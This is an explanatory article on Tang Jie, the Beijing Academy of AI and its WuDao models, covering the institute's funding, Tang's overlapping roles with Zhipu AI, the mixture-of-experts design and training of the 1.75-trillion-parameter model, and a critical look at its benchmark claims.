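# Tang Jie, the Beijing Academy of AI and the WuDao models: the origins of Zhipu AI

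## Who is Tang Jie, and how did he come to lead WuDao at the Beijing Academy of AI?

Tang Jie is a professor of computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing. From autumn 2020 he led WuDao, a programme of very large AI models at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit institute founded in November 2018 and backed by the Beijing government. In June 2021 BAAI presented WuDao 2.0, which it said had 1.75 trillion parameters and was the largest AI model in the world. Tang is also a founder and the chief scientist of Zhipu AI, a company also known as Z.ai and listed in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas Technology. A team from Tsinghua started Zhipu in June 2019, more than a year before WuDao began, so the company did not simply grow out of the institute's project. Tang had a role in the university laboratory, the institute and the company, which worked alongside one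 another.

### Tang's work before WuDao

Tang earned his doctorate at Tsinghua in 2006 and joined its computer science department the same year, according to the university's staff profile, *TANG Jie*. His laboratory there is the Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG). He spent most of his career on knowledge engineering, writing programs that pull facts out of messy documents and arrange them so that a computer can search them.

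The best-known result is AMiner, a database of researchers that his team launched in 2006. Its software collects scholars' profiles in several languages and works out who has collaborated with whom. It must also tell whether two papers by "J. Tang" come from one person or two. AMiner estimates researchers' influence and suggests partners for joint work. It had indexed more than 133 million researchers by the time Tsinghua University published *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI*, a feature on WuDao. Tang's team presented a paper on AMiner at a data-mining conference in 2008, and it won the field's test-of-time award in 2020.

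Tang's group introduced XLORE, a knowledge graph in Chinese and English, in 2013. A knowledge graph stores facts as points, which represent items such as people, cities or chemicals, and links, which represent the relations between them. English Wikipedia is far larger than the Chinese one, so a graph built from Wikipedia alone would contain far more facts in English. The group added two Chinese-language encyclopedias to narrow the gap, and later used XLORE to help train WuDao. Tang had therefore worked on the shortage of good Chinese data for years before anyone in Beijing proposed a Chinese answer to GPT-3.

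### The Beijing Academy of AI

BAAI opened on 14 November 2018 at a technology convention in Beijing. *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* (Deng, 2018) reports that the science minister, Wang Zhigang, and the mayor, Chen Jining, attended. On the same day, officials announced the Zhiyuan Action Plan, through which the city would carry out the 2017 national AI plan. BAAI's Chinese name is also Zhiyuan.

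Accounts differ slightly on which government bodies were behind BAAI. Xinhua's *Beijing issues action plan to promote AI industry* (2018) put the plan under the guidance of the Ministry of Science and Technology and the city. The Beijing Municipal Government says the city's science commission and Haidian, the university district, launched BAAI, and Deng also describes the city and the district as directing and supporting it. Most likely, the ministry lent its authority while the city and the district ran the institute. BAAI is a non-profit, and Deng classes it as a "new research and development institution", a label Chinese officials use for institutes outside the older system of state academies. Beijing had already set up two others, for brain research and for quantum information.

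The academy's backers included Tsinghua, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the companies Xiaomi, Baidu, ByteDance, Meituan-Dianping and Megvii, an image-recognition firm. That list comes from *AI Politics Is Local* (2020), a profile by DigiChina, a Stanford-based project on Chinese technology policy. The first dean was Huang Tiejun, who headed the computer science department at Peking University. Zhang Hongjiang was chair of the council by June 2021. He had worked at Microsoft and then run the software company Kingsoft, according to SCAI's *Hongjiang ZHANG* (2023), a conference biography.

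The clearest figures for public support are for funding individual scientists. In April 2019 BAAI announced support for 100 AI scientists a year until 2021, with more than 500,000 yuan (about 74,800 US dollars) a year for each, according to Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019). DigiChina counted 65 of these "Zhiyuan Scholars" by January 2020, against a target of 300 over three years. At the announced rate, 65 scholars would cost at least 32.5 million yuan a year, and all 300 at once would cost at least 150 million, or about 22 million dollars. These are minimums for one scheme, not BAAI's whole budget, and they don't show what WuDao cost. DigiChina noted that no major public document came with the Zhiyuan plan, which makes the total hard to reconstruct.

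The government also supplied data and took a specific interest in large models. Xinhua Silk Road's *Beijing launches China's first super-large intelligent model system* (2021) reported that the local government had backed BAAI to lead the building of a platform for training such models, with WuDao as a key part. The newspaper reporter Feng was therefore fair in calling BAAI a government-funded institute in *US-China tech war*, even though its members included private companies.

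Tang was part of BAAI before WuDao existed. In January 2020 DigiChina described him as head of its Center for Open Data Research, which was meant to set standards for open data and build a platform for sharing it. The work suited Tang, who had created AMiner. By March 2021 he had a higher post, which English sources translate as academic vice president, vice director of academics or academic vice dean. Synced, which covers AI research, called him academic vice president in its report on the launch of WuDao 1.0 that month. He was therefore probably promoted between the two dates, though DigiChina may have left out a title he already held.

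The date he gave up the post is less certain. *大模型时代的认知智能* ("Cognitive intelligence in the age of large models"), a set of Tang's lecture slides from about August 2023, lists only Tsinghua under his name, as does *GLM* (Tang, 2024). He may well have left BAAI by then, but a title slide is weak evidence, since professors often leave off their second and third jobs.

### How professors could hold several posts

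BAAI's scientists could keep their university posts. The institute was meant to be a second affiliation, which let it assemble large teams without hiring people away from other employers. Only four of the 65 scholars DigiChina counted worked in the private sector. The rest were professors, researchers or heads of academic institutions, who received the stipend along with discretionary research money and data. Huang said they could choose their own projects, except for topics on a list that BAAI kept private. Huang himself was running a university department when he became dean.

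At the time of WuDao, Tang was associate chair of his department at Tsinghua, the senior academic at BAAI and a founder of Zhipu. Synced reported that in March 2021 BAAI was discussing uses of its models with several organisations, including Alibaba, the search firm Sogou and Zhipu. Tang therefore had a role on both sides of the discussions with Zhipu. Three months later, BAAI, Zhipu and the chatbot company Xiaoice presented Hua Zhibing, a "virtual student" that ran on WuDao, and enrolled it in Tang's department. According to Tang's personal web page, *Jie Tang*, his former postdoctoral researcher Sha Yuan became a leader at BAAI.

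Tsinghua was open about all of this. Its feature on WuDao mentions Zhipu as a start-up that Tang and his team had created to further develop the uses of such models. Zhipu came before WuDao, though a reader of the feature could easily conclude the opposite.

### How WuDao began

A language model is a program that calculates which words are likely to fill a gap in a text or to follow it. Its *parameters* are the adjustable numbers in that calculation. The equation of a straight line, y = ax + b, has two parameters, a and b, while a large language model has billions. *Pretraining* is the first, general stage of setting them. The program predicts the missing or next words in a passage, compares its prediction with the real text, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more probable. It repeats this across an enormous body of text, which nobody has to label by hand because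 the text itself supplies the answers. A shorter stage afterwards adapts the model to particular tasks.

More parameters give a model more capacity to store patterns, which is why developers advertise the number. But a huge model can still do worse than a small one if its training stops early or its data are poor.

In May 2020 the American company OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, far more than its predecessors. It wrote fluent English and could take on many tasks without being trained specially for each. BAAI's project followed within months. According to Synced, its purpose was to promote China's own research on such models.

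Tang told Craig Smith, host of the podcast Eye on AI, that the idea for WuDao came to him at Tsinghua in 2018 and that the project officially started at the end of September or the beginning of October 2020. *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)* (Thompson, 2022) reproduces the transcript, which is dated 26 January 2022, but the conversation must be older. Tang called 2018 "three years ago", spoke of the autumn of 2020 as last year, and mentioned work finished in June, so he was probably speaking in the second half of 2021.

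The official start fits what BAAI showed a few months later. The date of the idea rests on Tang's memory and conveniently puts him ahead of GPT-3, but his 2023 slides give it some support. They reproduce pages on successive generations of AI that he labels as coming from a 2019 talk, and refer to a five-year plan for "cognitive" models that began in 2019. This makes it believable that he wanted machines that reason, and had a programme for building them, before GPT-3 appeared. It is weaker evidence that he already planned to build them by training the largest model possible.

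The team had more than 100 scientists, drawn from Tsinghua, Peking University, Renmin University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In March 2021 they presented WuDao 1.0, which was four separate lines of work under one name. Synced gave these descriptions and sizes:

- **Wen Yuan**, a language model for Chinese and English, with 2.6 billion parameters.
- **Wen Lan**, a model that connects pictures with Chinese text, with 1 billion parameters and 50 million image-text pairs as training data.
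- **Wen Hui**, a model aimed at reasoning and other "cognitive" abilities, with 11.3 billion parameters, which could also write poems and draw pictures.
- **Wen Su**, a model for predicting the structure of proteins and other biological molecules, with 100 gigabytes of protein data behind it.

None of these models was very large. Wen Hui, the largest with a published size, had about a fifteenth as many parameters as GPT-3. It was also the branch closest to Tang's laboratory. Tsinghua credits Wen Hui with GLM (a pretraining method), P-tuning (a way of adapting a trained model) and CogView (a system that generates images from text), among other methods. Tang is the last author on the main paper for each of these three, a position that usually goes to the head of the group.

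### What Tang has said about where AI is going

Tang told Smith that WuDao's ambition was to "pre-train the world's data", meaning all data of all kinds. According to Hua's (2021) newspaper report, *全球最大智能模型“悟道2.0”在京发布*, Zhang Hongjiang emphasized size at the launch of WuDao 2.0. He compared large models to power stations that turn data, the fuel, into intelligence for everyone on the grid. Tang's remarks that day put more stress on having data and knowledge drive the system together, so that machines could think as people do. Tang, who had built the knowledge graph XLORE, also told Tsinghua's writers that the next generation of tools would join language models to knowledge graphs and logical reasoning.

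He told Smith that Chinese researchers were still learning from Americans and Europeans and simply worked harder, 12 or 14 hours a day. He described three stages for catching up. WuDao had first followed GPT-3 and DALL-E, OpenAI's picture generator. Starting then or at the beginning of the next year, it would produce work comparable with OpenAI's, better in some parts and worse in others. After that, he hoped to build the best. He worried that a break in cooperation with the United States would delay Chinese research because China lacked powerful chips. He insisted that the science was for the whole world, but also said that part of the work was "national research", done on demand under a state research plan.

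The other guest on the programme was Connor Leahy, a founder of EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built open language models. Leahy asked whether Tang expected machines to reach human level in their lifetimes. Tang answered that within 10 to 20 years AI would do better than people at most cognitive tasks, provided the task could be put in computational terms. He was "quite sure about that", and said machine consciousness would take 50 years.

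Leahy then said that the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, among others, feared that very powerful machines might escape human control. Tang agreed that this was very important and that there should be a policy to control it, but he first wanted to know whether such machines were possible at all: "If we cannot do that, why should we worry about that." He thought that governments should regulate general AI but not pretrained models, and that international cooperation was possible.

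These answers are hard to reconcile. If Tang was quite sure that machines would overtake people at most mental work within 20 years, he had largely accepted that powerful machines were possible. His threshold for government action would also have exempted his own programme. WuDao relied entirely on pretrained models, and its final goal, he told Smith, was a system that went beyond the Turing test (the test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation). If general AI was going to come out of pretraining, a government that waited for it before acting would be late. However, he was answering in his second language on a poor connection, and Leahy did not press him.

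By 2023 Tang's tone had changed. He wrote on his slides that ChatGPT showed Chinese research on large models was still a generation behind, and he repeated this in 2024. He also set a new timetable: match OpenAI within one year, make original research advances within three, have people and AI working together within five, and reach general AI within ten. The date for general AI was still within his earlier forecast, but the date for consciousness had moved a great deal, since the ten-year stage now included giving machines a rudimentary form of it. The first-year goals included fully independent intellectual property and exploring uses in national security and ideology. These goals were quite different from his emphasis two years earlier on science for all the world, although he may have written the slides with officials and funders in mind.

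*Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut* (Lv, 2026) reports that on 8 January 2026, the day Zhipu's shares began trading, Tang wrote to staff that the company had always aimed to make machines think like humans. He had used almost the same words about WuDao in 2021. He also claimed that GLM-4.7, released in December, had brought Zhipu level with the leading international models, and he set the goal of becoming an internationally leading firm during 2026, according to *AI large-model company Zhipu gains more than 13% in HK debut* (Wang, 2026). By his own account, the parity he had expected around the start of 2022 came about four years late, though a founder's letter on listing day is unlikely to offer a cautious comparison with competitors.

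Two days later, he spoke about the progress of AI models at a conference that Zhipu hosted with a Tsinghua laboratory. According to Deep News' *Zhipu Founder Tang Jie*, he said that models could handle only basic questions in 2020, were taking on graduate-level problems and real programming work by 2023 and 2024, and had been improving fast since 2025 on HLE, an exceptionally hard exam for AI systems.

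His priorities have shifted too. In 2021 he told Smith that it was urgent to build applications with more than 30 big Chinese companies, but not to train still larger models. In a mid-2026 memo to Zhipu's staff, he put general AI ahead of short-term commercial returns. He named the new strategy the "Touch High Plan", and its first line of research is long tasks that an AI system completes by itself. "Anything short of the summit is failure," he wrote, as quoted in The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*.

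## What was the 1.75-trillion-parameter model, and how far was it trained?

BAAI announced WuDao 2.0 on 1 June 2021, the first day of its annual conference in Beijing. The model had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3's 175 billion. Hua reported that this beat the record of 1.6 trillion held by Google's Switch Transformer. BAAI also called it China's first model with over a trillion parameters. Global Times' *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021) repeated the claims in English the next day.

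The size of the training data is usually given as 4.9 terabytes. In an interview with Craig Smith, transcribed in *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)*, Tang broke this down into 1.5 terabytes of Chinese text, 1.4 of English text and 2 of images. He was describing the data the project had collected and cleaned, which limits what the 1.75-trillion-parameter model could have been trained on but doesn't show how much of it was used.

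Descriptions of the model also differ. Tsinghua University called it a natural-language model that could also produce images, while Eye on AI's *Episode #091* called it "sparse, multimodal", the second term meaning that it handles both text and images. But Du (2021), in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI*, reported from the conference that BAAI credited its best image results to "sub-models" such as CogView. When Connor Leahy asked Tang how WuDao dealt with images, Tang described CogView, a separate and far smaller system. The announcement grouped several models under one name, and it is uncertain whether the largest ever generated images.

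### How a mixture of experts works

Comparing WuDao 2.0 with GPT-3 by size is misleading. GPT-3 is a dense model, which uses every parameter on every piece of text, whereas WuDao 2.0 was a mixture of experts, in which most parameters are unused at any given moment.

Both kinds of model split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately and usually holds most of the layer's parameters. A mixture of experts replaces a layer's single feed-forward network with many parallel ones, called experts, and adds a small network called the gate or router.

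He, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *FastMoE*, set out the procedure. For a token x, the gate gives every expert a score. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores, where k is often 1 or 2, and skips the others. Each chosen expert i computes an output Eᵢ(x), and the layer adds these outputs together, each multiplied by its score sᵢ:

y = Σ sᵢ · Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts.

Suppose a layer has four experts, the gate scores them 0.6, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.05, and k is 2. The layer runs only the first and third experts and returns 0.6 × E₁(x) + 0.25 × E₃(x). Because the output depends on the scores, training can improve the gate along with the experts. If an expert helped with a token, training raises that expert's score for similar tokens.

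This feedback can also leave some experts barely trained, because an expert that does slightly better early on gets more tokens, learns more from them, and then attracts still more. An uneven load also wastes hardware, since machines whose experts get few tokens must wait for those whose experts get many. Developers usually add a penalty to the training objective that grows when the load is uneven. Huawei's engineers later replaced the learned gate in their own trillion-parameter model with a fixed random table that assigns tokens to experts, which spreads the work by design (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *PanGu-Σ*).

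The other difficulty is moving data between machines. Hundreds of large experts don't fit on one processor, so engineers spread them over many machines. At every layer with experts, each machine must send its tokens to the right experts, which are often on other machines, and collect the results. The number of tokens each machine will receive isn't determined until the gate has assigned them to experts. He and colleagues therefore had the machines count the tokens bound for each expert, exchange those counts, and reserve the right amount of memory before sending the tokens.

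### What FastMoE added

Google had already trained models this way, using its own TPU chips and software. FastMoE, which the Tsinghua and BAAI team released in March 2021, brought the method to ordinary graphics processors (GPUs) and to PyTorch, the free software that most researchers used. A developer could convert an existing language model with two lines of code. In Zeta Alpha's *FastMoE and Wu Dao 2.0* (2021), an interview with Tang and FastMoE's main programmer, Jiaao He, Tang called FastMoE a cornerstone of WuDao 2.0 and said that reaching a trillion parameters without it would have been very difficult.

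Much of the gain came from processing tokens in groups. A simple PyTorch version handles tokens one at a time and reaches less than 5% of a GPU's peak speed, because GPUs are built to multiply large blocks of numbers. FastMoE gathers all the tokens bound for the same expert, processes them as a block, then restores their original order. He told Zeta Alpha that this made the work up to 47 times faster.

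The paper's tests were small. On one GPU, FastMoE was faster than an existing PyTorch program at every setting tested. On a cluster with one GPU in each machine, going from one GPU to two halved performance. Quadrupling the number from two to eight then raised throughput only two and a half times, from 10 to 25 trillion operations a second. Jiaao He and colleagues blamed the time data spent travelling between machines.

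They also trained a 12-layer GPT-style model with 96 experts per layer on eight GPUs for 70 hours. Each token went to two experts, and the team halved the experts' inner width so that the model did about as much arithmetic per token as the dense model they compared it with. The dense model completed training steps about three times as fast, but the mixture of experts still ended with a lower loss, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. This is decent evidence that extra experts help at a modest scale, but little evidence of what happens with several hundred experts per layer on a supercomputer.

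Tang told Smith that FastMoE was much faster than Google's system, and that his team already had its code when Google published on the method "last year", meaning 2020. The FastMoE paper has no speed comparison with Google's system, which was not public. According to He, he joined WuDao in late 2020. His code may have come before Switch Transformer, which Google published in January 2021, but it is unlikely to have come before GShard, Google's 600-billion-parameter mixture of experts from mid-2020.

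FastMoE had no load balancing in March 2021. By June it supported the balancing methods of both Switch Transformer and GShard, according to Hua. Tang still described balancing as unfinished in the July interview, but his answer repeats the March paper almost word for word, so Hua's account is probably more current.

### How many parameters does a token use?

The best-documented relative of WuDao 2.0 is a model with 1.93 trillion parameters in *BaGuaLu* (2022), a paper by Ma, He and colleagues, with Tang among the authors, on training very large models on a Chinese supercomputer. It has 12 layers with 400 experts in each. A token enters an expert as a list of 4,096 numbers, which the expert expands to 49,152 and then shrinks back to 4,096. Each expert therefore contains two tables of weights, one for each step:

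2 × 4,096 × 49,152 ≈ 0.403 billion weights.

Multiplying by the number of experts and layers gives nearly the whole model:

12 × 400 × 0.403 billion ≈ 1.93 trillion.

Each token uses only a small fraction of the model's parameters. If the gate picks one expert per layer, the token passes through 12 experts, which hold about 4.8 billion parameters. The attention parts add about 0.8 billion, for a total of about 5.6 billion. With two experts per layer, the total is about 10.5 billion. These active counts are calculated from the published dimensions, not reported figures, and they leave out the table that turns tokens into numbers.

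The same can be done, more roughly, for the 1.75-trillion model, thanks to two remarks in Tsinghua University's *GLM-130B*, a post from the summer of 2022 about a later model. Tang led that project too, and the post lists him under both Tsinghua and BAAI. The team recalled that it had built "WuDao 1.75T" from a dense model of 4.8 billion parameters by raising the number of experts to 480. Multiplying 4.8 billion by 480 gives 2.3 trillion, which is too much, but a mixture of experts copies only the feed-forward parts and shares the rest. The numbers work out if the copied parts held about 3.64 billion parameters and the shared parts about 1.16 billion:

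1.16 billion + 480 × 3.64 billion ≈ 1.75 trillion.

On that reading, a token would use 4.8 billion parameters with one expert per layer, or about 8.4 billion with two.

| Model | All parameters | Used on one token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion |
| *BaGuaLu*'s 1.93-trillion model | 1.93 trillion | about 5.6 billion (one expert per layer) or 10.5 billion (two) |
| WuDao 2.0, from the post's figures | 1.75 trillion | about 4.8 billion (one) or 8.4 billion (two) |

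So WuDao 2.0, though ten times larger than GPT-3, probably did between a twentieth and a thirty-sixth as much computation on each token. Its size record over Google's Switch Transformer also looks less impressive. The extra 150 billion parameters amount, on these figures, to about 40 of WuDao 2.0's 480 experts. Designers can choose the number of experts in this kind of model, and the main obstacle to adding more is memory.

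The saving also applies to training. *Yuan 1.0* (2021), a paper on a Chinese dense model with 245 billion parameters, puts GPT-3's training at 3,640 petaflop-days, where one petaflop-day is a million billion operations a second for a whole day. Training a model that used 4.8 billion parameters per token on the same amount of text would take roughly 100 petaflop-days, not counting time lost to moving data. Training WuDao 2.0 thoroughly would therefore have taken much less computation than its size suggests, and its size is not evidence that BAAI used more computation than OpenAI had.

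The FastMoE test did show some benefit from the extra parameters, but nobody on the team claimed that a mixture of experts was worth as much as a dense model of equal size. Tang told Zeta Alpha that the added parameters were "not guaranteed" to make a model perform better, and He said that the general ability of such models was still unclear. A year later, the Tsinghua University post stated outright that mixtures of experts performed worse than dense models of the same size. The team also regarded building a dense model with a hundred billion parameters as a new challenge, although it had already built a mixture of experts with 1.75 trillion.

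### The runs on the Sunway supercomputer

The team needed a supercomputer because the model required so much memory. Ren and colleagues estimated that training a trillion-parameter model takes about 16 terabytes to store the parameters and the values the training method tracks for each one. At that rate, 1.75 trillion parameters need 28 terabytes, which would fill about 875 GPUs with 32 gigabytes of memory each before they processed any text. Tang told Smith that his team trained models of 10 billion and 100 billion parameters on normal hardware and used China's Sunway supercomputer for the largest. According to Du, BAAI got access to supercomputers through members who also worked on the national supercomputing projects.

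Tang's 2023 lecture slides cite *BaGuaLu* under the heading of WuDao 2.0, which makes it the closest thing to a technical paper on the model BAAI announced, but it describes other models. Ma and colleagues ran models of 1.16, 1.93, 14.5 and 174 trillion parameters on the new Sunway machine, but none of 1.75 trillion. The 1.93-trillion model also has 400 experts per layer, while the one described in the Tsinghua post has 480. These two models are probably closely linked, built by overlapping teams with related software.

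Most of the paper is about whether the machine could run such models and how fast. Its only loss curve is for the 1.93-trillion-parameter model, over 500 iterations on half of the machine. An iteration is one round of reading a batch of text and adjusting the parameters. The loss fell to 3.46, which the authors describe as near convergence, the point where more training brings little improvement.

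That description is hard to accept in its usual sense. If the loss is in the usual units, 3.46 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 32. *Yuan 1.0* lists a loss of 1.73 for GPT-3, which corresponds to about 1 in 6. The models had different data and split text into tokens differently, so the two losses aren't strictly comparable, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

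A loss curve can also mislead because loss drops steeply at the start of training and then falls slowly for a long time, so the curve can look flat when most of the learning is still to come. In *Yuan 1.0*, for example, the loss of the 245-billion-parameter model fell fast over the first 10 billion tokens and then flattened into a long tail, and the paper's compute figures imply about 180 billion training tokens in all. The Sunway run would have needed batches of 20 million tokens to get through even 10 billion in 500 iterations. That is possible on a machine of that size, but the model would only have reached the start of the tail. "Near convergence" most likely means that the steep drop was over.

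Ma and colleagues also used different text, the corpus Alibaba had assembled for M6, its own series of large models, rather than the 4.9 terabytes Tang described. Even a complete record of that run would not show how much of BAAI's data went into WuDao 2.0.

Tang told Smith that in June 2021 the team had "already trained a 100 trillion parameter model", but immediately added that they had not trained it to convergence. "We just proved that we have the ability to do that," he said. He may have meant the 174-trillion-parameter model in *BaGuaLu* and rounded down. Later in the conversation, he said the team was holding off on training its largest model properly while it looked for a new algorithm.

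### The evidence on the 1.75-trillion model itself

Tang never said how long his team trained the model that BAAI announced. No paper devoted to it, downloadable weights or model card (a developer's short description of a model's training, uses and limits) appears to be public. BAAI did release FastMoE's code for free, and Tang said its website publicly listed more than 20 smaller models, some of which could be used online. He said that the largest model was too expensive to host, that BAAI hoped to offer access later, and that some of the code would run only on the supercomputer.

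Huawei gave a fuller account of its own trillion-parameter model, PanGu-Σ. Ren and colleagues reported training the model, which has 1.085 trillion parameters, on 329 billion tokens over 100 days with 512 of Huawei's Ascend chips. They listed their sources of text and tested the Chinese part of the model on 16 tasks. They also named WuDao 2.0 among the existing trillion-parameter models, and said that only a few of these had come with broad test results and performed as hoped. They didn't say which ones, but WuDao 2.0 can hardly be among them, since no such results for it are public.

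It is reasonably certain that Tang's team could set up and run models of this size on Sunway, since *BaGuaLu* documents runs both smaller and larger than 1.75 trillion parameters. The evidence that a model with 480 experts and 1.75 trillion parameters existed is the team's own account. This account is fairly credible, because the Tsinghua post mentions the model in passing, with specific numbers, while explaining its shortcomings. The claim that the team trained it on Sunway is an inference from Tang's remark about where the largest models ran.

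How far the training went has to be inferred. Several facts suggest a short run: BAAI presented WuDao 2.0 less than three months after the far smaller models of WuDao 1.0, the closest documented run lasted 500 iterations, and the team's stated aim with its biggest model was to prove that it could be done. But Tang told Smith that many Chinese partners had copied the model onto hard disks and taken it to their own companies, because BAAI did not want to host anything so large. Companies would have had little reason to do that if the model had learned nothing, though Tang named none of them and gave no example of what they did with it. BAAI most likely trained the model enough to produce sensible output, but stopped well before it had learned as much as 1.75 trillion parameters could hold.

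## How was WuDao 2.0 received, and did its claims hold up?

At the launch in June 2021, Tang showed a list of nine benchmarks, or standard tests, on which BAAI said WuDao 2.0 had beaten the best earlier systems. Analytics India Magazine's *Wu Dao 2.0* reproduced the list, which gives the rival system for each test but not the BAAI model that beat it. The last column below is therefore partly inference.

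| Test | Task | Rival named by BAAI | BAAI model most likely tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS COCO, image generation | Draw a picture from a caption | DALL-E | CogView |
| SuperGLUE, few-shot | Answer questions about English texts, given a few examples | GPT-3 | Wen Hui (P-tuning) |
| LAMA | Recall facts | AutoPrompt | Wen Hui (P-tuning) |
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | Microsoft's Turing-NLG | Wen Hui (GLM) |
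| MS COCO, English retrieval | Match photos with captions | OpenAI's CLIP, Google's ALIGN | Wen Lan |
| MS COCO, multilingual retrieval | The same in several languages | UC2, M3P | Wen Lan |
| Multi30K | The same in several languages | UC2, M3P | Wen Lan |
| ImageNet, zero-shot | Sort photos into categories without training on examples | CLIP | Wen Lan |
| UC Merced Land-Use, zero-shot | The same with aerial photos | CLIP | Wen Lan |

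CogView's place in the table is certain, since its developers published the result. The two P-tuning entries are almost as certain, because Synced credited that method with record results on knowledge extraction and few-shot SuperGLUE in March 2021, more than two months before WuDao 2.0 appeared. GLM is the natural candidate for LAMBADA because it is trained by filling in blanks.

The five Wen Lan entries are less secure. Wen Lan places pictures and sentences in a common space, where a picture lies close to the words that describe it. Retrieval and zero-shot classification both depend on this. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) describes Wen Lan 2.0, with 5.3 billion parameters, as better than CLIP and ALIGN at such tasks. But it also counts M6, which Alibaba built with Tsinghua, as part of the WuDao 2.0 release, so some of these results may have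 come from M6.

None of the nine can be traced to the 1.75-trillion-parameter model. The best reason to doubt this is Tsinghua University's remark that Wen Hui was "partly trained on" that model, which suggests that the two shared some work. But Wen Hui already had its P-tuning results in March.

The SuperGLUE entry can be reconciled with Tang's statement to Craig Smith in *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)* that his team had not compared WuDao with GPT-3 because it could not get access. OpenAI had published GPT-3's SuperGLUE scores, so BAAI could compare its own score with them without running GPT-3. But P-tuning uses the examples to train extra numbers that steer the model, whereas GPT-3 was only given the examples in its prompt. A higher score may therefore show that P-tuning makes better use of a few examples, but it does not show that WuDao was the more capable model.

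### CogView against DALL-E

CogView's result is the easiest to examine because Ding, Yang and colleagues (2021) published the method, scores and code. The system treats an image like text. An encoder turns a 256 by 256 pixel image into a 32 by 32 grid of tokens, each chosen from a list of 8,192. A dense model with 4 billion parameters learns to predict these 1,024 tokens one after another from the caption, and a decoder turns them back into pixels.

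The team trained CogView on 30 million pairs of images and Chinese text, using 512 of Nvidia's V100 chips for 144,000 steps. At 6.7 million tokens per step, that is about 960 billion tokens, or 29 passes through the data. The CogView paper also gives a figure of 96 billion, which is probably a decimal error. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, training on 960 billion tokens would take 2.3 × 10²² operations, close to Ding and Xiao's estimate of 2.68 × 10²². CogView therefore had a long and thorough training run, which the 1.75-trillion-parameter model probably never had.

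The comparison with DALL-E used a score called the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An image-recognition network converts each picture into a list of numbers that describe its features. For the real photographs (r) and the generated pictures (g), the evaluators calculate the average list, μ, and a table, Σ, of how the features vary together. The score is:

FID = |μᵣ − μ₉|² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^½), where the subscript 9 stands for the generated set and Tr means the sum of a table's diagonal entries.

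A lower FID score is better, and zero means the two collections have the same average and spread. FID compares whole collections, so it doesn't measure whether any picture matches its caption.

Both systems lose fine detail when they compress images into tokens, so OpenAI had also compared real and generated images after blurring both equally. The CogView team did the same on 30,000 captions from MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs.

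| Blur radius | 0 (sharp) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E | 27.5 | 28.0 | 45.5 | 83.5 | 85.0 |
| CogView | 27.1 | 19.4 | 13.9 | 19.4 | 23.6 |

On sharp pictures, CogView led DALL-E by only 0.4 points. Ding and colleagues read DALL-E's scores off a published chart, which could easily introduce an error that large. Two older systems, DM-GAN and DF-GAN, beat both models with 26.5. CogView led by a wide margin only on blurred pictures.

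The two systems' pictures were also selected and processed differently. OpenAI generated 512 pictures for each caption and kept the best, while the CogView team generated only 60 to save computing time, which should have favoured DALL-E. But the CogView team increased the contrast of its pictures by a factor of 1.5, and chose among them with a method that had produced better FID scores than OpenAI's method in the team's own tests. Because DALL-E was not public, the team couldn't determine why CogView scored better. Its guesses included CogView's training, which may have been more stable and more extensive, and the cartoons in DALL-E's training data, which look unlike the photographs in MS COCO.

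Human judges also compared 2,950 groups of pictures. They picked CogView's as the best 37% of the time and real photographs, passed through CogView's compression, 59.5% of the time. Three older systems shared the remaining 3.5%. The comparison didn't include DALL-E. DM-GAN, which had tied for the best score on sharp pictures, came last with the judges, so FID is a poor guide to what people prefer. Tsinghua's claim that CogView "significantly outperforms" DALL-E is fair for the scores on blurred pictures. Tang went further and told Smith that its performance was "much better", which the tests don't establish.

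### What outsiders could check

CogView's code and model were public, and its demonstration website showed pictures that hadn't been selected for quality. Outsiders could also use FastMoE and the smaller WuDao models, but only BAAI's partners had copies of the largest one. AI Business' *Chinese AI academics claim to have created the world's largest language model* (2021) reported that researchers and companies could apply to use WuDao for free, though in practice this most likely meant the smaller models. Ding and Xiao found that the WuDao platform was still open to applicants in January 2023.

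BAAI also released data. Ding and Xiao describe its WuDaoCorpora as 2.3 terabytes of cleaned Chinese text and 300 gigabytes of English. Accounts of WuDao 2.0's own training data differed, however. Analytics India Magazine divided the 4.9 terabytes into 1.2 of Chinese text, 1.2 of English text and 2.5 of Chinese image data, which is less text and more images than in Tang's breakdown. It identified the English text as the Pile, a public collection assembled by EleutherAI, Connor Leahy's group.

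Tsinghua University made a faulty efficiency comparison when it wrote that a 198-billion-parameter version of Wen Yuan needed only 320 GPUs to run, while GPT-3 used 10,000. Stored as 16-bit numbers, GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes, which fits on 11 GPUs with 32 gigabytes each. The 10,000 figure is the number of GPUs in the cluster Microsoft built for OpenAI to train its models. Even with a correct count, the comparison would have been between two different designs, because this version of Wen Yuan was a mixture of experts and GPT-3 was not.

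### The reaction in 2021

Chinese state media led with the model's record size, and foreign technology sites repeated it. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, quoted Blake Yan, an AI researcher in Beijing, who called large pretrained models one of the "best shortcuts" to general AI. Du, who attended the conference, warned that numbers give an incomplete picture and said BAAI's leaders could not talk for five minutes without mentioning OpenAI.

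In the United States, Kyle Wiggers of VentureBeat treated the launch as a warning and listed what the US government should do to close the gap with China. He wrote that WuDao could produce text indistinguishable from human writing, but he cited no test of this. He also reported that the Beijing government had put 340 million yuan ($53.3 million) into BAAI in 2018 and 2019.

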